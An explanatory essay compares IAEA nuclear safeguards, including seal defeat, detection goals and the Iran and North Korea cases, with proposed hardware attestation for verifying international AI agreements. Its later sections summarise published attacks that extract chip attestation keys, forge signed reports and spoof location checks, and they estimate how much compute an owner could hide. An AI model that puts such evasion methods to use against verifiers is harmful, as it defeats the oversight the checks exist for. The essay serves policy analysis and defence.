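The IAEA says that it cannot provide absolute assurance. Instead, it has set goals for how much missing material it should be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability.

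The amount is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing. How soon the agency should detect a diversion depends on the *conversion time*, an estimate of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of the glossary sets these goals for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material and activities:

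| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

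For accountancy, the 2001 edition gives detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and a false-alarm probability that is usually 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% and gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability. Even with a 20% chance of detection each year, a state that took the risk five years in a row would have a 67% chance of being detected at least once, if the years were independent.

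These goals are not legally binding on the agency. According to Cochran, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the original numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. The agency now sets targets state by state. It considers which routes to a bomb are technically open to a state, then decides, for example, how likely inspectors should be to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

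Cochran argued that the goals were too lenient. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, which would lower the plutonium threshold from 8 kg to 1 kg. In the example with 2 kg cans, the state would then need to open only one can instead of four, and the inspectors' chance of catching it would fall from 0.76 to 0.3.

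He also found it puzzling that the agency allowed a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. That conversion time seemed realistic to him because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a month would be too short for the IAEA to report to its board, the board to report to the Security Council, and diplomats to stop the state. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

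Inspectors also need to combine accountancy with other measures, because a state could hide a diversion within the difference between the recorded and the measured inventory. Cochran put this difference at 0.5% to 1% of throughput in a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. For a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, this comes to between half and one significant quantity annually. Some commercial plants are ten times as large.

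### Risks that nobody has calculated

The agency's goal of 90% detection is a calculated risk, with a 10% chance of missing the diversion it covers. The agency chose and published the number, and critics such as Cochran could say why they thought the goals were wrong.

The risk that a seal has been defeated is much harder to quantify. The 2001 glossary says that the agency can quantify the probability of detection for accountancy, but makes no such claim for seals. The 2022 edition describes checking a seal as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering. It adds that analysts often assume such a test is error-free to simplify calculations, though some calculations allow for errors.

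Assuming that a check makes no mistakes may be reasonable when the question is whether an object emits radiation. It is less reasonable for a seal, because an adversary may be working hard to produce the wrong answer. If the state has tampered with five of the seals in the store of 100 containers, and inspectors check 37 at random, they have a 91% chance of finding tampering when the check never errs. The chance falls to 64% if the check misses half of the tampered seals it examines, and to zero if the state has a method that the check cannot reveal. If planners use 91% in all three cases, they take on a risk that nobody has decided to accept.

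The IAEA's 2022 glossary includes a vulnerability assessment in the process for authorising equipment, so the FVPS presumably had one, although the agency's own staff may have carried it out. But, like most of the tests by Johnston's team, the assessment may not have measured how often inspectors would miss an attack, and the calculation depends on that rate.

A planner who doesn't know the seal's miss rate can still repeat the calculation with several assumed rates, including the worst case in which every seal fails. If the other measures still meet the detection goal, the seal's quality matters little. Otherwise, the agency can add another measure or accept the risk knowing roughly how large it may be.

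### When do more layers make things worse?

Vulnerability assessors often hear layering used as a reason to do nothing. In *Security in Depth*, Johnston (2009) describes a scene he had witnessed at least two dozen times, including at nuclear facilities. Someone shows a security manager a simple, successful attack and a cheap way to prevent it, and the manager replies that there are multiple layers of security. This would be a good answer if the manager knew that the other layers would catch the attack, but managers often seem to give it instead of checking.

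A new layer can also make people careless about the old ones. Security Management's *Lessons for Layering* (2010) mentions a truck driver who left his cab unlocked with the keys in the ignition because he assumed satellite tracking would stop thieves. Johnston and Warner's checklist for security theater includes reliance on multiple layers and the addition of new technology to old without correcting the old technology's main weakness.

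The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known version of the argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States was hurrying to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) identified three ways in which more guards could mean less security. A new guard may introduce a common-mode error, for instance by being an insider who can disable the other protections. Guards may shirk because they expect somebody else to stay alert. Managers may overcompensate by taking bigger risks because they feel safer.

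Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that such a mechanism can outweigh the benefit of extra guards, but not how often this happens at real plants.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn added other ways a larger guard force might do harm, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews and other evidence that such effects had occurred at some American nuclear plants. But he thought the arguments showed only that managers should think carefully about how many guards they need, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and he noted that Sagan acknowledged this too.

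An inspector who knows that there is a camera may look less closely at the seal. In the earlier example without re-measurement, a carefully checked seal misses an opening with probability 0.5. Suppose that inspectors become careless after the agency installs a camera, and the seal's miss probability rises to 0.9. If the camera is independent of the seal and misses with probability 0.2, both miss with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is much better than the carefully checked seal alone. If the camera fails whenever the seal does, both miss with probability 0.9, and the agency would have done better without the camera.

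An independent layer can remain useful despite a good deal of human carelessness, while a layer that shares the seal's weakness may do harm. The agency cannot assume that two devices are independent just because they look different. Someone has to try to defeat the whole combination, ideally assuming that the seal has already failed. Inspectors also have to check each device as carefully as if it were the only one.

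Combining safeguards measures protects only against the kinds of cheating those measures cover. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the strongest version of IAEA safeguards. But an earlier version, designed mainly for declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections.

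## What do inspectors do when a seal's evidence is lost or doubted?

If inspectors can no longer trust a seal, they can check the uranium or plutonium it was protecting by counting and weighing the containers and measuring what is inside. To do this, they have to know that something is wrong and have access to the material. In Iran, the agency has known about a very large gap in its evidence since June 2025 but has not been able to close it.

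### From a cut wire to the Security Council

If an inspector finds that the seal wire on the door of a plutonium store has been cut, she records the seal's number and condition and keeps the pieces. Specialists can check the cut ends for tool marks, and the markings inside the seal can still show whether it is the one the agency attached.

She also asks the operator what happened. An operator who reported the break to the agency the day it happened is more believable than one who first mentions it when asked. Either way, she compares the explanation with other evidence. If a forklift broke the wire on 3 March, the camera footage should show a forklift there that day, and the site's records should show why it was there.

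A good explanation still doesn't prove that the plutonium is in the store, so the agency measures it. If the contents match the record, the inspector attaches a new seal and the matter can usually end there. If they don't match, or if the agency can't get in, the problem passes from inspectors to governments.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state must send a *special report* without delay if it thinks material may have been lost, or if containment has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could have removed material. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. The IAEA's board can eventually report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there was no diversion, even if it does not find that the state diverted anything.

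Most broken seals are probably accidents, and inspectors can resolve these cases by measuring the material. When a state openly removes seals, inspectors don't need to investigate the seals, but they still need to find out what happened to the material. Suspected covert defeat is harder to investigate because the seal may look intact, so the suspicion has to come from something else, such as a faint mark, a movement on camera or a can that weighs too little. In these cases, inspectors have a reason to secure the seal and measure the material before questioning the operator, since a question could warn an operator who is cheating.

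### What a new measurement can restore

Re-measurement works because the agency can compare the result with the amount of material that should be there, which it calculates from an earlier measurement and records of what has arrived and left since. If the material is all there, it makes little difference how long it went unwatched. A verifier who wanted to check a past computation would have no comparable stock to measure.

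The new measurement doesn't show where the material has been since it was last verified. A state could have lent it to another site to hide a shortage there, then returned it before the inspectors came. But the measurement does confirm that the material is in the store now and not in a bomb, which is most of what the agency needs to know.

Spent fuel in a sealed cask is much harder to recheck. A fuel assembly from a typical large reactor contains roughly half a tonne of uranium, so at 1% plutonium two assemblies hold about a significant quantity. A cask may hold twenty or more. Its thick walls block most of the radiation that inspectors could otherwise measure from outside to tell whether two were missing. To look inside, the operator may have to take the cask back to a pool or a shielded room and open it, which takes time and exposes workers to radiation.

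The agency therefore tries to verify the fuel before it goes into the cask. It was preparing to do this in October 2026 at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant, where the operator expects to start moving spent fuel to a new dry store in 2027. These details come from a Persian text of the agency's latest report on Iran, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Once the fuel is in dry storage, the agency will depend much more on its seals and cameras.

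Material that someone has moved is a different kind of problem. Measuring it may be easy, but inspectors have to find it first.

### Iran from 2021 to 2026

In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement requires. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether on 23 February 2021 and no longer allowed many of the extra checks. Some of the agency's equipment stayed in place, but Iran did not respond to requests for access to it. The conflict research organisation Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, as telling the board that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge was declining.

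In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA says that it consequently lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this knowledge will be impossible to restore.

The likely reason is that the agency had no complete account to compare a new count with. Just before June 2025, Iran's three declared enrichment plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in 125 groups. Inspectors with access could count those machines, but even a perfect count wouldn't show how many others Iran had built since 2021 and put elsewhere.

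Enriched uranium was in a better position because ordinary inspections continued and the agency kept measuring it. Then Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections at once and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In a September statement published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi said inspections had halted completely for the first time since Iran's safeguards agreement began.

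Inspectors had been at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, so the agency's information was very recent when it stopped coming in. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg and estimated the remaining 8 kg. At 60%, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Grossi estimated that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though he said this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

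On the day of the first attack in 2025, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that the country would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer to another location. The agency therefore could not assume that the uranium was still where inspectors had last seen it.

The IAEA asked Iran for access, updated design information and a special report on the uranium at the damaged facilities. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on 30 July, when verification was already overdue, the agency also reminded Iran of its own one-month goal for detecting the diversion of highly enriched uranium.

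Some inspections resumed. The agency returned to Bushehr in late August 2025, and in September Grossi and the foreign minister agreed on procedures for all the sites. Iran declared that agreement terminated in November. Even so, by the end of February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the damaged facilities.

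In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026), the IAEA reported that it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile at the damaged facilities, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether Iran had suspended enrichment, reprocessing and work on heavy water, as the Security Council required.

Commercial satellite pictures were a poor substitute for access. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency asked for access to verify the stock inside, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks. The agency also said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of activity at the damaged facilities without entering them.

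The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and verification stopped. By June the agency had returned only to Bushehr, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In February it could report that there had been no reprocessing at two sites in Tehran as of late December. In June it could no longer confirm this, although neither site was among those damaged in 2025.

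The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, describes much the same situation. Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium remain unverified, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Together, these equal the agency's June 2025 estimate for uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use. Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. The agency says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

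Iran argues that normal safeguards are legally untenable and impracticable while it is under attack or threat of attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This gives any inspected state a reason to worry about what an unfavourable report may lead to, though it doesn't prove that the findings caused the attacks. The agency has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, but says Iran cannot make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

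A memorandum of 17 June 2026 briefly offered another way to close the gap. According to Tabnak's text, the American and Iranian presidents agreed that a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it on site under the agency's supervision. The agency could presumably have measured the uranium during that work, but President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

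If inspectors reach the uranium, they can weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment. Finding the full stock would largely rule out diversion. A shortage would be much harder to interpret, because some cylinders may be under rubble and others may have burst. A broken seal at Fordow would also prove little, since a bomb could have broken it.

These reports contain no evidence that Iran secretly defeated a seal, and the agency's inability to verify the stock does not prove that Iran diverted any of it.

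### A known gap or a false record

North Korea is a shorter and more open example. In December 2002 it told the IAEA that it was restarting facilities it had frozen under a 1994 deal with the United States. It then cut the agency's seals and obstructed its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, including at a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

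North Korea cut the seals in public as a political signal. Other governments knew within days that they could no longer rely on the agency's account of the fuel, but they failed to turn this warning into an agreement that stopped the programme.

With an open break, the agency also knows the date when its knowledge ends. Inspectors last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025. The agency can keep its findings up to that date, record what happened afterwards as unknown, and ask for the measurements that would fill the gap.

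If someone secretly defeats a seal, the agency is left with a false record. It continues to count the material as present and has no reason to ask for a special inspection or alert its board. It may also put less effort into that store because everything there seems to be in order.

Routine re-measurement can expose the error, but perhaps not soon. Suppose a state has emptied one container and hidden the opening perfectly, and inspectors re-measure a random tenth of the containers each year. The chance that they still haven't measured the empty one after five years is

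0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The agency could therefore easily report for five years that the material was there. The gap in Iran involves far more uranium than one container holds, but the agency has at least been able to acknowledge the gap in every report.

Open removal can still do harm. Once a state has shut inspectors out, it can do whatever it likes with the material, whereas a state that cheats in secret has to keep the other measures from detecting the cheating.

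### Do old conclusions still stand?

After an open break in Iran, the agency did not withdraw its earlier uranium measurements, but it also did not present the estimate based on them as the current stock. It gave the same estimate, 9,874.9 kg, in September 2025, February 2026 and June 2026, each time as the figure for 13 June 2025.

Setting a date is harder if a whole type of seal turns out to be weak. If the agency learned in 2026 that someone could have defeated the seal all along, every intact seal of that type, back to the first one, would be weaker evidence than inspectors thought. The old conclusions would not necessarily be wrong, since other measures supported many of them.

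Later measurements can resolve much of the doubt. If inspectors measured a container in 2024 and found it full, its contents had not gone into a weapon in 2015, even if the seal was unreliable. Doubt remains about containers that nobody has measured since they were sealed, particularly those with no independent camera. Fuel that has since gone to a reprocessing plant or a repository is harder to verify, because inspectors can no longer measure it in its original form, or perhaps at all.

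Inspectors who doubt a single seal may need to make only one measurement, but if they doubt a whole type of seal, they would have to measure a large sample of containers at every store that used it. They could reasonably start with the most sensitive material that has gone longest without a measurement. Specialists could also re-examine old photographs or returned seals for traces they hadn't known to look for, but this wouldn't help against an attack that leaves no traces.

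The IAEA has revised its view of the past before. Its 2026 reports refer to a 2003 report on plutonium separation experiments that Iran carried out in a Tehran laboratory in the 1990s. More recently, it has pursued questions about undeclared material at several undeclared Iranian locations, and in May 2025 it gave its board an assessment of past and present issues together. In these cases it had evidence about what a particular state had done. A weakness in a seal affects every state where that seal is used but is not evidence against any of them, so the reports on Iran do not show whether the agency would reopen old results because of such a weakness alone.

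## How far do AI chips and their attestations resemble seals?

If an AI agreement relied on one type of chip, a flaw in that chip could cast doubt on past findings, as a weak type of seal would in nuclear safeguards. No international agreement yet relies on AI chips to verify compliance, but researchers have proposed hardware for this, and vendors already sell some of it. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 can undermine the protections in widely used processors.

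### What would an AI agreement verify?

Most proposals concern AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only uses of thousands of these chips for several months. At that scale, an agreement might require developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to address any serious risk before releasing the model widely.

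The verifier of such a rule would want to know where the chips are, how much they compute and what they run. The first two questions have nuclear counterparts. A hidden data centre is like an undeclared nuclear plant, and unaccounted-for computing time is like missing plutonium. The third question is newer, because nuclear material doesn't run software.

The proposals use several kinds of hardware:

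| Hardware | What a verifier could learn | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation keys and secure execution environments | Which software a chip runs | On sale in server processors and Nvidia's AI chips |
| On-chip logs for a verifier | What the chip has computed | Proposed |
| Location checks | Roughly where the chip is | Demonstrated, and in a bill before the US Congress in July |
| Separate monitoring devices | Data passing between chips, or power use | Proposed |
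| Tamper-evident enclosures for AI servers | Whether someone has opened a server | Proposed |

Vendors developed the hardware in the first row to protect their customers' data. A *secure execution environment* is a protected part of a processor meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing the work inside. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that it lets a cloud company run a chip that the manufacturer secures, while the customer controls the data. Nvidia introduced the feature for AI chips in its Hopper generation and planned it for the next, Blackwell, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

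A verifier would also need to work out which model, data and code a chip is using. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem when the chip's owner may be disguising them, even if the verifier can trust the chip's system software.

### From a key in the chip to the verifier

An *attestation* is a statement, signed with a key held in hardware, that reports what a chip is or which software it runs. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a server abroad is running an agreed monitoring program. With one of AMD's server processors, the check would go roughly as follows:

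1. During manufacture, AMD gives the processor a secret of its own. The processor derives a private signing key from it, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The owner starts the monitoring program in a secure execution environment. The processor computes a *measurement*, a 384-bit fingerprint of the program as loaded. Any change to the program gives a different fingerprint.
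3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the owner cannot reply with an old report.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and the version of its own internal software into a report, and signs it with the private key.
5. The verifier uses AMD's certificate to check the signature, then compares the measurement with that of the agreed program.

If everything matches, either the processor loaded the agreed program or someone has forged the report. The verifier is in much the same position as an inspector looking at an intact seal.

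Accepting the report also means trusting the vendor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to this system, says users must trust AMD not to have built a back door into the silicon, to keep its root keys safe, to supply authentic certificates, and to write internal software without exploitable flaws. It adds that the system protects the environment a program runs in but not the program itself, so a badly written monitoring program would still get a valid signature.

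A location check could use the same kind of key. A server at a known place sends the chip a number and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, the owner would need another computer closer to the server that has the key and answers for the chip.

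### Matching the parts

The elements of a seal programme have fairly close counterparts in attestation:

| Nuclear safeguards | AI verification |
|---|---|
| Unique markings inside the seal | Private key inside the chip |
| The agency's record of the markings | The vendor's certificate and the expected measurement |
| Inspection result | Signed report |
| Host state | Chip owner, or the state that controls it |
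| The IAEA | The verifier |

A forger can see the markings that identify a metal seal but has trouble reproducing them. Only secrecy protects the key that identifies a chip, because anyone who reads the key can easily copy it. The key is therefore more like the secret in an anti-evidence seal, except that an ordinary server processor does not erase its key when someone opens the server. Baker and colleagues include on-chip tamper-proofing among the designs that engineers still have to develop.

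The vendor has no good match in the table. The IAEA chooses its own seals and keeps its own record of their markings, but in an AI agreement the chips, keys and certificates might all come from a company in one of the countries under inspection. That country's rivals could reasonably fear that its government had ordered the company to certify false keys. Baker and colleagues cite untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security problems of on-chip verification. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A host state can insist on understanding the seals that foreigners bring into its plants, but with AI chips even the verifier might not understand the device.

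An attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine, like a tag moved to another container. A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined a common way to connect to a server and check its attestation at the same time. It found that an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server while the client's data went to a different, compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

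### The owner has the chip

AI chips and their attestations most resemble seals in who has physical access to them. In a data centre under an AI agreement, as in a plutonium store, the party that might cheat owns the building and employs the guards. Its technicians can open a server in private whenever they like, and a verifier who relies on attestation sees only the report. The recent attacks are directly relevant to this similarity.

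In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe how they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and signed false reports. The attack, first disclosed in October 2025, used equipment that cost under $1,000. They also ran AI work without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium announced a separate attack on Intel and AMD servers, using a device costing less than 50 euros. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reported in *DDRop* that they had forged Intel attestations after brief physical access, with $159 worth of parts.

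These prices are as striking as those for defeating seals, and they leave out much the same costs. The $159 excludes research and assembly labour. Chuang and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of the kind they built. A state could easily afford either sum, so the low prices matter mainly because a state would not need a large or conspicuous programme to start.

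The vendors do not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stated that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and added that AMD did not plan to provide mitigations. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies also consider the 2026 attack outside their threat models.

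That position makes sense for the product they sell. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and other customers, and the cloud company has a reputation to protect and guards at its data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the 2025 attacks require physical access, so machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* advises anyone relying on a platform to understand how well it is physically protected.

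Under an AI agreement, the building's guards would work for the party under suspicion. A protection designed to stop hackers may do little against the owner. Johnston and Maerli saw the same mismatch in the IAEA's use of domestic seals.

The experiments do not show how easily a state could deceive inspectors. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from the processors that manage a server, not from Nvidia's AI chips. They passed Nvidia's check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, which a better check on the machine's identity might catch. No one tested whether an inspector visiting the data centre would notice the added hardware, though a verifier who never visits could not notice it.

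### One key, many reports

An attacker has to go to the container to defeat its seal. At the median of 43 seconds that Johnston reported, defeating 10,000 seals would take about 120 hours of work on site. An attacker who has extracted a signing key can copy it to a computer anywhere in the world and sign 10,000 false reports in under a minute.

How much a stolen key helps a cheat depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts every report signed with a genuine Intel or AMD key, one stolen key could sign reports for a whole data centre. If the verifier keeps a register of every chip and its key, 10,000 reports signed with the same key would obviously be fraudulent. The owner would then have to attack every machine whose work he wanted to hide, much as a state has to open every container. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects, which let strangers' computers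 join a network based on an attestation, are introducing lists of approved processors.

A register makes more work for an owner who attacks his own registered machines, but it does not stop him. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so a secret project on 2,000 chips would occupy 250 servers. If altering each server took one technician an hour, four technicians could alter them all in about eight working days. That is a small effort for a state, but any of the technicians might reveal what they had done.

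### What nobody can measure again

Inspectors who stop trusting a seal can usually go back and measure the plutonium. If a verifier learns that an owner could have forged its chips' attestations for the past two years, examining the chips will not reveal what they computed, because a chip that trained a forbidden model last year looks the same today as one that forecast the weather.

Records can fill part of the gap. Baker and colleagues describe schemes in which a verifier reruns parts of a declared computation on chips it can trust and checks that the results agree. The verifier would not have to repeat all of it. Suppose a developer divides the record of a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them. If the verifier picks 45 segments at random and reruns them, the probability that it picks no false one is about

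0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10.

Repeating less than a twentieth of the work would therefore give about a 90% chance of catching the fraud. This assumes that the developer kept the data and code, that rerunning a segment reproduces the original result closely enough, and that a false segment fails the check. The last assumption may be the weakest. Baker and colleagues list recognising data and code designed to pass such a test as an open problem.

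Rerunning declared work can't reveal undeclared work. To detect that, a verifier could compare the declared total with an estimate of what the chips could have done, based on measurements such as power use. This resembles material accountancy and has a similar weakness at large sites, where a small percentage error can hide a lot of work. A project that runs 2,000 chips for 60 days uses 120,000 chip-days. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides a million chip-days in 100 days, so if the estimate is uncertain by 1%, the owner could hide 10,000 chip-days, a twelfth of what the project needs. With a million chips, the owner could hide a million chip-days, enough for eight such projects.

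### Enclosures, heat and repairs

A tamper-evident enclosure around each server would give the verifier evidence of entry that does not depend on the chip. But an AI server is harder to enclose than the cameras and casks that nuclear inspectors seal.

One reason is that an AI server needs cooling, power and data connections, so its enclosure must have openings that someone could exploit. A server with eight powerful AI chips can give off about 10 kilowatts of heat, as much as several domestic electric heaters, and air or liquid has to carry that heat away. A sealed cask of spent fuel also gives off heat, but it needs no power supply or network connection.

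Repairs may be a bigger difficulty. A cask can stay shut for years, but servers break down and have to be opened. If 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 servers and 1% of the servers need opening each month, technicians will have a legitimate reason to break 12 or 13 seals every month. The verifier could send someone to watch each repair, which takes a lot of inspectors' time, or require the owner to leave broken servers shut until the next inspection, which takes machines out of use. It could also let the owner's staff reseal the servers, but that leaves the party under inspection in control of the evidence, the same difficulty as with Sweden's spent-fuel casks.

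Baker and colleagues still list designing and manufacturing suitable enclosures for AI servers as an open challenge. The problem would be easier for a few small clusters used only to check other computers' work, because the parties could guard them together and accept some lost computing time.

### What an update can repair

Software gives an AI verifier one clear advantage over the IAEA, which cannot improve an old metal seal once it is on a container. A chip vendor can correct some flaws by releasing an update that owners install on thousands of machines without replacing hardware. AMD released such an update in December 2025 for a flaw that requires physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the update as an extra layer of defence, since the flaw was outside the system's threat model. A verifier can also refuse reports from chips whose internal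 software is out of date.

Updates cannot fix some flaws in the hardware itself. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that no update could change the part of its current processors that their attack exploits. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that a real fix requires new hardware. Stolen keys can pose the same problem. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone could extract the root secret behind attestation keys on one generation of AMD processors.

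A verifier that no longer believes the attestations from AI chips may have to wait for new chips. AI chips cost far more than seals, and their owners buy them to do useful work, so the owners will not throw them away for this reason alone.

### Should verification depend on the chips?

In 2023 Baker compared the main obstacles to on-chip verification with those in nuclear arms control and was cautiously hopeful. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the obstacles would be no worse than ones states had already overcome. For example, owners might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states had disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimated that data centre inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards inspections or less.

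Baker's optimism depended on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing secrets, and on states building a limited verification system that they could expand quickly. The later attacks show that widely used commercial processors do not yet meet the first condition. The attacks do not refute his argument, partly because he expected inspectors to visit data centres and check the chips, with several layers of defence against tampering.

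Two years later, Baker and colleagues recommended spreading the risk over six layers of verification: the chips' own security features; network taps, which intercept data passing between chips; sensors for quantities such as power use; whistleblower programmes; interviews with staff; and the work of national intelligence agencies. They think each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

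They think the on-chip layer could be the most precise, because it could give the clearest view of what a chip does. But it has what they call severe security challenges, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Network taps and sensors have the advantage that engineers could add at least some versions to existing data centres. Engineers could also design them for security from the start, with both sides vetting the taps.

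Such designs do not rely on the AI chips, but they still need other trusted hardware. The taps and sensors would be in the owner's building, like the IAEA's cameras, and the trusted clusters that analyse the data would also need protection. The parties could, however, inspect a few simple devices more thoroughly than many thousands of complex chips. If the same type of enclosure protected both the taps and the sensors, a single flaw in it might compromise both.

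Confidentiality, however, is a reason to rely on the chips. Unlike a seal, which reveals nothing about what is in the container, a network tap may carry a company's most valuable model. Baker and colleagues want the analysis of this data to be confidential, and warn that careless verification could leak sensitive information and concentrate power. A secure execution environment is attractive partly because it could check a model without showing it to the verifier, so parties who distrust the chips may need another way to protect their secrets.

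Advocates of on-chip location checks want to act sooner. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), by a current or former analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, calls for making the checks standard practice because the United States does not know where its exported chips end up. Researchers have already demonstrated timing-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced American chips. In July 2026 its supporters expected the Senate to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

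The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the change would be small because chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. Trade associations reply that the technology needs validation on a global scale first. The Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate the checks at that scale without deploying them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required feature could make chips easier to attack.

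Both arguments may be right, because software that is cheap to add can still give attackers a new target. Neither covers an owner who extracts a chip's key and has another computer answer in the chip's place. An imperfect check might still be worthwhile against smugglers, because they would have to do extra work on each chip, and a chip that stopped answering would attract attention. A treaty between rival states would need stronger evidence.

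Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology. A flaw in a processor would not affect them, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

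## What should an AI verification regime do when trusted hardware proves breakable?

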